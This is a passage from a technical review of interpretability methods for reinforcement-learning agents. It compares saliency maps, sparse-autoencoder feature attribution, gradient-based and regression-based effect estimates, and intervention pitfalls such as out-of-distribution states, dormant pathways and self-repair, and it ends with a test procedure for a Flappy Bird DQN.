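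In the recordings, by contrast, maps made by blurring showed all five enemies as more salient when close, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. Under intervention, only one enemy showed a clear relation. The interventional estimates are too noisy to show that the recorded association is spurious. For four of the five enemies, their p-values imply standard errors larger than the slopes in the recordings, so an effect of the recorded size could easily have gone undetected.

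Only the Amidar score experiment measured an effect on how the agent played. The Breakout and enemy-distance experiments measured how a saliency map responds to the game, and none of the three measured action values. The agents learned with A2C, which trains a policy and a state value but no action values (Q). Estimating an effect on Q would require making the same Toybox edits with a DQN and recording its action values before and after each edit.

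Better saliency methods would not remove the problem. Even with the best maps in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, a person still has to infer from bright pixels that "the agent is avoiding that enemy", and this kind of inference was tested for few of the 46 claims.

### Intervention attribution

The same question applies to SAE features, where the answer is easier to measure. Researchers usually select these features because their strength varies with some behaviour, and then ablate or steer them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether that association predicts the effect of the intervention, and begins by defining the effect.

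Let x be the activations of a layer, F(x) the network's output and Δ(x) an edit, so that the edited activations are x + Δ(x). The *intervention attribution* of the edit is

α = mean over inputs of [ Δ(x) · ∇F(x) ].

The gradient ∇F(x) gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. For a layer with two activations, if the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and the edit adds (2, 1), the attribution for that input is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The output would change by this amount if the gradient stayed constant along the edit.

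A *backward pass*, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the whole gradient for one input. Computing the attribution of each feature in the layer then takes only a multiplication. Guo and colleagues used an SAE with 131,072 features for one model, and ablating them one by one would take a separate run for each feature on every input.

### Why recordings cannot settle the effect of an edit

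Recordings cannot distinguish the effects of two activations, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every frame, just as they could not distinguish the effects of a ball and paddle that always moved together. If Q("up") is always twice the activations' shared value, all four of these networks fit the recordings perfectly.

| Network | Q("up") at (1, 1) | Effect of adding 1 to x₁ | Effect of adding 1 to both |
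|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 2x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q = 2x₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Q = 10x₁ − 8x₂ | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Q = −3x₁ + 5x₂ | 2 | −3 | 2 |

Adding t(x₁ − x₂) to the formula, for any number t, changes nothing in the recordings, where x₁ − x₂ is always zero, but it adds t to the effect of increasing x₁ alone by 1. The recordings therefore can't determine the size or sign of that effect. In these linear networks, they do determine the effect of adding 1 to both activations, because that edit stays on the line x₁ = x₂, where the recorded frames lie.

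Guo and colleagues prove this for any number of activations. If the average edit moves the activations outside the directions in which the recorded ones vary, any effect is compatible with the recordings, unless a further assumption restricts what the network can be. The result covers every score, however sophisticated, that depends only on recorded activations and outputs. Correlations, differences between group averages and regression coefficients are all scores of this kind.

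The gradient does not have this limit because it is computed from the network's weights rather than from the recordings. At the point (1, 1), the four networks can be distinguished by their gradients, which are (2, 0), (0, 2), (10, −8) and (−3, 5).

### Three ways a regression goes wrong

A correlation alone doesn't predict how much an edit will change the output, so Guo and colleagues convert it into a prediction by regressing the output on a feature's recorded strength and multiplying the slope by the average size of the edit. They show that this prediction differs from the intervention attribution by exactly three terms.

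- The *Stein residual* appears when the output curves. A regression measures the slope between recorded points, which can differ from the network's average sensitivity at those points.
- The *omitted-variable term* appears when the feature varies together with other activations that affect the output. The regression credits the feature with their influence, but the edit leaves them where they are.
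- The *edit–gradient covariance* appears when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together. Ablation removes most where a feature is strongest, and the network may be unusually sensitive in just those cases. Steering adds the same amount everywhere, so this term is zero.

Guo and colleagues illustrate each term with a small example. The table's last column adds the change the edit would actually cause, which follows from the output formula.

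| Recorded activations | Output | Edit | Regression | Gradient | Actual mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the x³ example, the gradient comes closer than the regression but still misses a quarter of the change. In the example with two activations, the gradient is exactly right. But in the ablation example, the regression is exactly right and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two. That edit moves x from 2 to 0, and the regression is fitted to recordings that include both values. The gradient extrapolates from the slope at x = 2, which is steeper than the average slope between 2 and 0. The regression can therefore predict a large edit better than the gradient does when the edit ends at an activation found in the recordings,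 so the gradient's predictions need checking against real edits.

### How the predictions fared in four language models

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a published SAE for one layer of each model. The models answered short prompts in eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving an antonym or adding two numbers. The output F was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

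They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects. The selection method, FDFI, scores a feature's importance from recordings and allows for correlations among features. They then set one selected feature at a time to zero, at every prompt position except the first, and compared the actual change with the two predictions.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, regression | Correlation with actual change, gradient | Correlation with actual change, regression |
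|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The regression predicted the correct sign less often than chance, partly because of how the predictions were scored. It used the feature's strength only at the last position of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and the comparison counts every such prediction as a miss. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, around a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a predicted change of practically zero, almost always because they were inactive at the last position.

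Regressions on a feature's average strength over all positions largely fixed this blind spot. Their estimates still differed in sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average, and typically overstated the effect's size by a factor of about 3 to 18. The narrow regression was therefore not the only problem, although this comparison is with the gradient estimate, not the actual ablation.

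In the Gemma models, the gradient nearly always got the sign of each change right, but the correlations show that it predicted the size only moderately well.

Steering offers a fairer comparison, because Guo and colleagues steered at the last position, which the regression also uses. With very small steps, the gradient matched the measured effect almost perfectly in all 380 cases. This mostly checks the arithmetic, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. In a more demanding test, with steps as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient still had the correct sign in 93% to 98% of cases, compared with 50% to 83% for the regression. At five times that size, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most of the features FDFI had selected.

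The regression also overestimated the size of effects. For a steering step of one unit, the attribution of a typical FDFI feature was only 3% to 5% of the change that the regression predicted. A noisy slope could produce some overestimation by chance, so Guo and colleagues simulated the effect of noise alone. None of the 20,000 simulations for any model gave a typical ratio as small as the real one. They found less support for the idea that the two estimates systematically disagreed in sign. Among the 141 FDFI features for which both estimates differed clearly from zero, the estimates had opposite signs for 27.

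### What carries over to action values

All of these outputs were log-probabilities, so the percentages are not direct evidence about a game-playing agent. The definition still applies to such an agent, with Q(s, a) in place of F. Computing the gradients takes one backward pass for each action, or a single pass for a difference such as Q("up") − Q("down"). In the Pong example, where Q("up") = 2e, the gradient is 0 for the ball and 2 for the paddle in every frame, however closely the two move together.

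In a DQN's last hidden layer, the gradient gives the exact effect of an edit of any size because the action values are linear in the activations. In earlier layers, it only estimates the effect. The proofs assume that the gradient changes smoothly, as it does in the four language models, but many DQNs use ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. The gradient through an inactive unit is zero even if a slightly larger edit would switch the unit on and greatly change the action values.

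The result about recordings depends on how many directions the recordings cover. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the recordings in a group varied along at most ten directions, whereas GPT-2 has 768 activations at each position. More than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

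An agent can easily record 50,000 frames, which could cover every direction in a 512-unit layer. The strict impossibility result might not apply in that case. Regression would still be unstable in directions with little variation, and curvature and omitted variables could distort its estimates.

Scoring estimated effects for individual states, rather than averages, requires pairs of inputs that differ in one known respect. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides such pairs for text. People rewrote short restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal: food, service, ambience or noise. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the original and rewritten reviews is the effect of changing that aspect, and the benchmark scores an explanation method by how far its estimate is from this effect. A game whose state researchers can set could supply similar pairs without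 human writers. For example, Toybox could draw the same Amidar frame with an enemy in two places, and the difference in a DQN's action values would be the known effect used to score each method's estimate.

### Features that match but never fire

Researchers also judge SAE features by geometry. They usually say that an SAE has recovered a known feature of the network if one of the SAE's entries has nearly the same direction in the activations as that feature. A common threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.90. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether features that pass such a threshold also behave correctly under intervention.

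The test used a toy network that compresses 32 input features into 8 activations and then reconstructs the inputs. Because the network is so small, each feature's true direction is known. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the rest. Bal trained two SAEs on its activations, a good one that allowed 4 active entries at a time and a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. He matched each feature to the SAE entry with the most similar direction, presented the feature alone 500 times, and checked whether the entry became active. He then ablated the entry and, in a separate test, steered it.

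In the main run, all 22 features passed the threshold in the good SAE, but 2 of the matching entries never became active when their feature was present. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed, and 3 of the matching entries failed in the same way. The two failures in the good SAE had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have excluded them.

The abstract gives a much higher figure for the poor SAE, 77%, from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched entries never fired. Those 22 were all the matched pairs, including many that did not reach the 0.90 threshold, so the 77% does not describe features that had passed the test. The relevant figures are 2 of 22 and 3 of 18.

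Bal traced both failures in the good SAE to pairs of features that the toy network represents as opposite directions on one axis. The same problem could arise in an agent that plays Flappy Bird. Suppose the agent represents "the bird is above the gap" by a direction d and "the bird is below the gap" by −d. An SAE may learn one entry for the axis, but an entry can only be zero or positive, so it becomes active only when the bird is above the gap. Its direction matches that of the "below" feature perfectly except for the sign. Ablating the entry while the bird is below the gap would change nothing, and a researcher might conclude that being too low doesn't affect the agent's action values.

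When Bal instead steered the silent entries in the negative direction, the intended features rose by 203 and 310 times as much as the other features moved on average. The same entries had no effect under ablation but a very specific effect under steering, so a result from one method cannot replace a result from the other.

Cosine similarity was still informative on average, but it was less reliable for the poor SAE, which needed checking more. Among the entries that fired, its correlation with the logarithm of the specificity of the ablation effect was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one.

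This is a small study by one author, with a single training run for each SAE in the main results. Bal also tried the method on a published GPT-2 SAE with 83 concepts, using a lower threshold of 0.5 because the true directions in GPT-2 are unknown. Only 7 concepts passed, and 1 of the 7 matching entries never fired. This shows that the problem can occur outside toy networks, but not how common it is.

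### Choosing which features to test

An associational score that predicts effects poorly may still be useful if it ranks the features with large effects near the top. Guo and colleagues tested this in 28 combinations of model and task. In each, they identified the selected feature with the largest response to steering and checked which method had ranked it first. Choosing at random would pick that feature in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

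| Size of the steering step | Gradient | FDFI score | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest recorded activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the highest activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The two associational scores did no better than chance at picking the strongest feature from the list. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this to only 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards to illustrate the result, so it is not evidence beyond the counts in the table.

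Associational scores did better at finding a useful group of features. Guo and colleagues also used several methods to select sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on prompts they had not used to select it. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or regression coefficient in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than FDFI sets in 23, but the average advantage was uncertain and could be zero, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect. The comparison also somewhat favoured attribution, because that method chose sets to maximise the predicted effect of this kind of ablation.

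Results for the robot policies were also mixed. Selecting features by key moments helped in OpenVLA but not in the movement part of π0.5.

Discarding a feature because its association is weak is riskier than including one because its association is strong. Atrey and colleagues suggest that a lack of statistical dependence can rule out a causal hypothesis without any intervention. This usually works, but effects can cancel. Suppose an agent playing Pong has Q("up") = e − 0.9b, where e and b are the standardized heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. If e and b have a correlation of 0.9, the score is uncorrelated with b, although raising the ball alone by one unit lowers the score by 0.9. A feature with a large effect can also show no detectable association if it hardly varies in the recordings.

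There is little reason to start from correlations for features inside a network whose weights are available, because a backward pass ranks every feature in a layer at once and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs of the network. Correlations are more useful when the weights are unavailable, or when the feature is something like an enemy's health, which can be read from the game but hasn't yet been located inside the agent. With either method, the list of candidate features should be long, since the feature with the strongest effect may rank well below the top. The effect reported in the explanation should be measured by actually editing the feature, with the same size and kind of edit that the explanation describes, in states that weren't used to choose the feature.

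## How an intervention can mislead

Editing a feature and running the agent again measures how the network responds to the edit, which may differ from the effect of the feature. The edit may have changed something else, put the network into a state that never occurs in play, or caused changes in later layers that hide the feature's effect.

### When the edit changes the wrong thing

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of edit to an agent's input.

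| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Moving the player to a new position |

A *fat-hand* intervention is meant to change one thing but changes others too. Whether an edit is fat-hand depends on which concepts the researcher wants to keep fixed. Suppose someone raises the bird in Flappy Bird by 5 pixels to find out how its distance to the upper pillar affects the action values. The edit also takes the bird 5 pixels further from the lower pillar, so the measured effect reflects changes in both distances. Lowering the upper pillar instead would keep the distance to the lower pillar the same but narrow the gap between the pillars.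 No edit changes only the distance to the upper pillar, so the researcher has to report what else changed.

Many saliency methods blur or mask part of a frame. This usually distorts the frame, so the resulting image may not match any state of the game.

Changing the game's state instead, as Atrey and colleagues did with Toybox, rules out distortions but not fat-hand interventions, because moving the bird in a simulator changes its position relative to both pillars, just as moving it in a picture editor does. They also warn that repeated edits would not work well on agents with memory, which can retain information from earlier frames.

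### States the agent never met in training

Training corrects a DQN's action values only for the states in its experience. For other states, the values depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Suppose that the heights of the ball (b) and the opponent's paddle (e) never differ by more than 1 in any training game of Pong. These two agents then give "up" the same score in every training frame:

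Q("up") = 2e and Q("up") = 2e + 10 · max(0, |b − e| − 1).

If a researcher sets b to 2 and e to 0, the first agent's score is 0 and the second's is 10. Both measurements are correct. The second agent's score could matter a great deal if the game changed, but it is not evidence of how that agent has been choosing its moves so far.

The same thing can happen to activations inside the network. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disk of radius 1 around (0, 0). Copying the first activation from the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disk, even though both values come from real states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying single activations between enough pairs of states produces combinations outside the natural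 region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They also found that three common methods pushed language models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two group averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (described below).

This can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. But an unusual state can also activate units that are inactive in ordinary play. The table relabels a small numerical example from Grant and colleagues for an agent that goes up when its score, the sum of three hidden units, is positive. The researcher subtracts the average activations of the "down" frames from those of the "up" frames, then adds the difference to the activations of each "down" frame.

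| Frame | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" frame 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Up" frame 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both "down" frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Down" frame 1, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Down" frame 2, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the action in both "down" frames, but this overstates its success. The first change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural frames. The second comes from unit 1, which the agent also uses in ordinary "up" frames.

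One remedy is to move the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural "up" states. Grant and colleagues report that unit 3 then stays inactive and the decision no longer changes, and they conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural state. That conclusion is sound for unit 3, but a mixture of natural states may itself be unnatural. Here the nearest mixture is halfway between the two "up" frames, and the network gives it a score of 0, as if it were a "down" frame.

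An unusual state can also have delayed consequences. In an extension of the example, the same edit produces the expected class until a context variable exceeds 0.75, and then the output switches to a third class. Without the edit, this switch happens only when the variable exceeds 1. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in several contexts.

When an edit stays in place while an agent acts, the agent can drift into unfamiliar situations, and its failures there add to the measured effect. Jin and colleagues tested this on the robot policy π0.5 with 12 tasks, starting from positions where the unedited robot had succeeded. Suppressing a highly ranked feature throughout the run lowered the success rate to 16.7%. Suppressing it for only 30 steps left the rate at 58.3% or 71.1%, depending on when the steps occurred. Some of this difference is due to the larger number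 of edited decisions. For a DQN, a researcher can avoid the problem by applying the edit at one recorded state at a time and reading the action values before the agent acts.

### Success through a pathway the network doesn't use

Patching a single direction can produce the expected result even if the network never uses that direction. Grant and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed this by combining activations that have no effect on later layers with *dormant* ones, which could affect the output but don't vary between inputs.

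Suppose a Pong agent's network has two activations, x₁ and x₂. Activation x₁ is 1 when the ball is high and 0 when it is low, but no later layer uses it. Later layers would add 2x₂ to Q("up") if x₂ changed, but x₂ is always 0, so the agent ignores the ball.

Now suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction d = (0.71, 0.71) from a frame with a high ball into one with a low ball. The feature's strength along d is 0.71 in the first frame and 0 in the second, so the patch adds 0.71d, and the activations become (0.5, 0.5). Q("up") rises by 1. The patch has turned a difference in x₁ into a change in x₂, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent responds to the ball. Patching both activations in full gives (1, 0) and no change in Q, so comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole layer is a useful way to catch this error.

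The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for a direction that produces the desired output. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) does this by training a map from activations to candidate variables, so that swapping a variable between two inputs changes the output as predicted. The search optimizes only for the right output, regardless of which pathway produces it.

Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues by disputing how often such pathways matter in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested both positions on four language models. They added artificial pathways that were inactive on all their test prompts, then switched them off to see which interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When the added pathways were easy to detect in individual units, 81% to 100%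 of DAS's successes on this task depended mainly on those pathways. On a grammar task in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, the share was at most about 7%.

These results show that the search will use such a pathway if it is the easier route, but they don't show that ordinary networks contain one. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on unusual activity in later units. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the most promising directions. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded only the strongest natural direction and the one DAS had previously found, none of the 2,232 successes relied on such activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task did.

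On the whole, this supports Wu and colleagues for standard interventions. But the test detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which an added pathway drove individual units outside their range.

### Why distance is a poor warning sign

A common safeguard is to check that the edited activations stay close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The edited lengths are within the natural range, but the similarities may not be, since a value above 0.99 can still be below 0.997.

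An intervention that keeps the agent's state close to natural ones can still mislead. Liu and Chen scored several distance measures by how often they ranked a success through an added pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. They suggest this may be because an added pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

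Their alternative looks at what happens after the edit. They run the model again but hold each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears:

hidden contribution = max(0, preference − preference with limits) / typical natural preference.

This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the added pathway was visible in individual units. When only the combination of units was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. It would be easy to apply to a DQN by recording each unit's range separately for frames where the agent goes up and frames where it goes down. A large hidden contribution would be a reason to distrust an effect, but a small one would not prove that the effect is genuine.

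Another option is to steer DAS away from unusual activity while it searches. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on the easily detected pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. But when Liu and Chen excluded the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes on this task still came from those pathways.

### When other parts of the network compensate

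An ablation can have no effect because a later part of the network makes up for it. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Suppose that

Q("up") = x + max(0, 1 − x),

where the second term is a backup unit. In a frame with x = 1, the backup is 0 and Q is 1. Ablating x raises the backup to 1, so Q does not change, although x supplied the whole score before the edit.

If the researcher holds the backup at its recorded value of 0, ablating x lowers Q to 0. The *direct contribution* of x is therefore 1, even though the *total effect* of removing it is 0. Both are worth reporting because the total effect predicts how the agent would behave without the feature, while the direct contribution describes how the agent computed this score. However, ablating x while holding the backup fixed sets both to 0, which never happens in ordinary play.

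Two features can also carry the same information from the start. If Q("up") is the larger of x₁ and x₂ and both are 1, ablating either one changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the score by 1. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first layer of the vision and language part of π0.5. Removing one random feature there lowered the robot's success rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, so 16 separate losses would add up to about 11 points. Removing 16 random active features together lowered it by an average of 45.5 points, with a range of 15.5 to 89.8 across four groups of tasks.

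The larger combined loss suggests redundancy but doesn't prove it, because removing 16 features is also a bigger edit, and the robot may tolerate small disturbances but not large ones. The edit's location also matters. Removing 16 features in layer 16 had almost no effect, which Jin and colleagues attribute to such a late edit reaching few of the layers that produce movement. A small effect may therefore reflect backup features or the edit's location, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent doesn't use the feature. Testing groups of features helps, but this SAE's 2,048 features form about 2.1 million pairs, so a researcher can test only some of them.

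### Effects that change from state to state

Suppose a Flappy Bird agent has a feature for "the gap is close". Strengthening this feature should make the agent act more decisively, but the right action depends on where the bird is.

| State | Effect on Q("up") − Q("down") |
|---|---|
| Bird below the gap | +1 |
| Bird above the gap | −1 |
| Mean | 0 |
| Mean size, ignoring the sign | 1 |

The mean of zero hides both effects, as in the earlier example of averaging over states. A mean can also make a feature look more consistent than it is. If 90% of the recorded frames show the bird below the gap, the mean is +0.8, and a reader might expect the feature to favour "up" everywhere.

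In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) investigated how common such variation is in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They removed one SAE feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then compared the directions of these changes by averaging the cosine similarity over pairs of contexts. This average is close to 1 if a feature always has the same kind of effect, and it is −1 in the two-state example above.

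Consistent effects were very rare. Hoang and colleagues selected features from three SAEs for their role in recalling which country a city is in, and 10,632 of these features had enough usable contexts. Only 25 consistently changed the scores in one direction. Another 14 had effects along a single line but with both signs, as in the table. About 2,000 had effects that varied along a few directions, and most of the rest fitted no clear pattern. Among 239 features selected for tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, only three had effects in one consistent direction.

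A feature can be important without having a consistent effect. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In one of the SAEs, removing nine features selected for a word-matching task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet most of the selected features had no single consistent effect.

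These percentages may not apply to agents. A language model scores many thousands of tokens, so its effects can point in many directions, while an agent with two actions has only two scores to change. But the same mechanism could easily produce opposite signs in an agent, as it does for "the gap is close". A researcher can report the spread of the effects and also look for a condition that explains it, such as whether the bird is above or below the gap. The researcher should confirm that condition on new states, because almost any set of effects can be divided into neat groups once the results are known.

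### Can a causal test support any explanation?

These problems all concern an edit to a particular feature, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection to tests that first search for a way to read the feature out of the network. Liu and Chen summarise the objection as saying that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues add that this result depends on several assumptions, including that the map is powerful and non-linear.

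An invented Pong agent shows how this can happen. The ball (b) and the opponent's paddle (e) are each either low (0) or high (1). The network stores both heights, and the agent goes up whenever e = 1. Now consider a false explanation:

1. The agent checks whether the two heights match.
2. If they match, it goes up for a high ball and down for a low one.
3. If they don't match, it does the opposite.

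This rule predicts the right action in all four states, although the agent never compares the heights.

To test the rule, a researcher swaps the supposed "match" variable between frames and keeps the ball fixed. In a frame where both heights are 1, replacing "match" with "no match" should make the agent go down. A flexible map can extract b and e from the activations, compute whether they match, make the swap, and convert the result back into activations. A high ball with no match means a low paddle, so the map sets e to 0, and the agent goes down as predicted. The other swaps succeed in the same way. The test therefore appears to confirm that the agent compares the heights, even though the map computed the comparison.

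One response is to allow only linear maps, as Grant and colleagues do in their analysis, but a linear map fails in this example. Starting from the same frame, taking the variable from a frame where only the ball or only the paddle is low should make the agent go down. If both are low, their heights match, so under the explanation the agent should go up. But a linear map adds the two separate changes together, so the agent would still go down.

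A test restricted to linear maps may miss a feature that the network stores non-linearly, so the result depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Linear maps can also mislead in other ways, since the DAS searches that found Liu and Chen's added pathways used a single linear direction.

Another response is to test the map under conditions it was not fitted to. Grant and colleagues did this with artificial data by fitting maps to one group of classes and testing them on another. Maps trained to keep edited activations close to natural ones transferred better than maps trained only to produce the right output. Such a test exposes a map that has memorised its training examples, but the map in the Pong example would pass it because it works in every state. One could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If that also succeeded, the success would be due mostly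 to the map rather than to anything the network had learned.

The objection is weaker for a fixed direction from an SAE, because the direction is linear and the SAE learned it without information about the result the researcher hoped for.

### A test procedure

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature in a DQN that seems to represent the bird's distance to the upper pillar. The following checks address the problems above.

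1. **Replace its value with one from a real state.** The researcher patches in the feature's strength from a recorded frame that differs as little as possible in other respects. This makes unnatural combinations less likely. Limiting later units to their recorded ranges then shows whether the effect depends on unusual activity.

2. **Sweep the size of the change.** In a further bowl-lifting test, Jin and colleagues scaled another feature. Compared with no edit, the lift changed by −14.1 cm at zero strength, −0.5 cm at half strength, +0.9 cm at 1.5 times the normal strength and +0.6 cm at twice the normal strength. The complete ablation alone would have suggested a much stronger influence than the moderate edits do. A sudden jump beyond the recorded range may indicate that the edit has activated a new pathway.

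3. **Compare it with random features, using edits of equal size.** In the movement part of π0.5, partly suppressing a selected feature lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%. An equally large edit along a random direction lowered it to 89%, so nearly half of the loss may have little to do with that particular feature. In another of Jin and colleagues' tests, amplifying a selected feature made the robot lift a milk carton higher, but amplifying a random feature by the same factor worked about as well.

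4. **Report the spread over states.** The report should give the mean effect, its standard deviation, and the share of states with each sign. The 16.7% success rate under constant suppression shows why. It is an average of ten tasks in which the robot always failed and two in which it always succeeded, so it describes none of them.

5. **Make the same change in the simulator.** The researcher moves the pillar in the game, lets the game draw the frame, and compares the change in the action values with the change from the internal edit, state by state. If only the simulator's change has an effect, the agent may represent the distance elsewhere, or later layers may have compensated for the internal edit. If only the internal edit has an effect, the feature may not represent the distance, or the edit may have used a pathway that stays silent in play. If both have the same effect in most states,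 including states that the researcher did not use to find the feature, there is good evidence that the agent uses this feature to respond to the distance.
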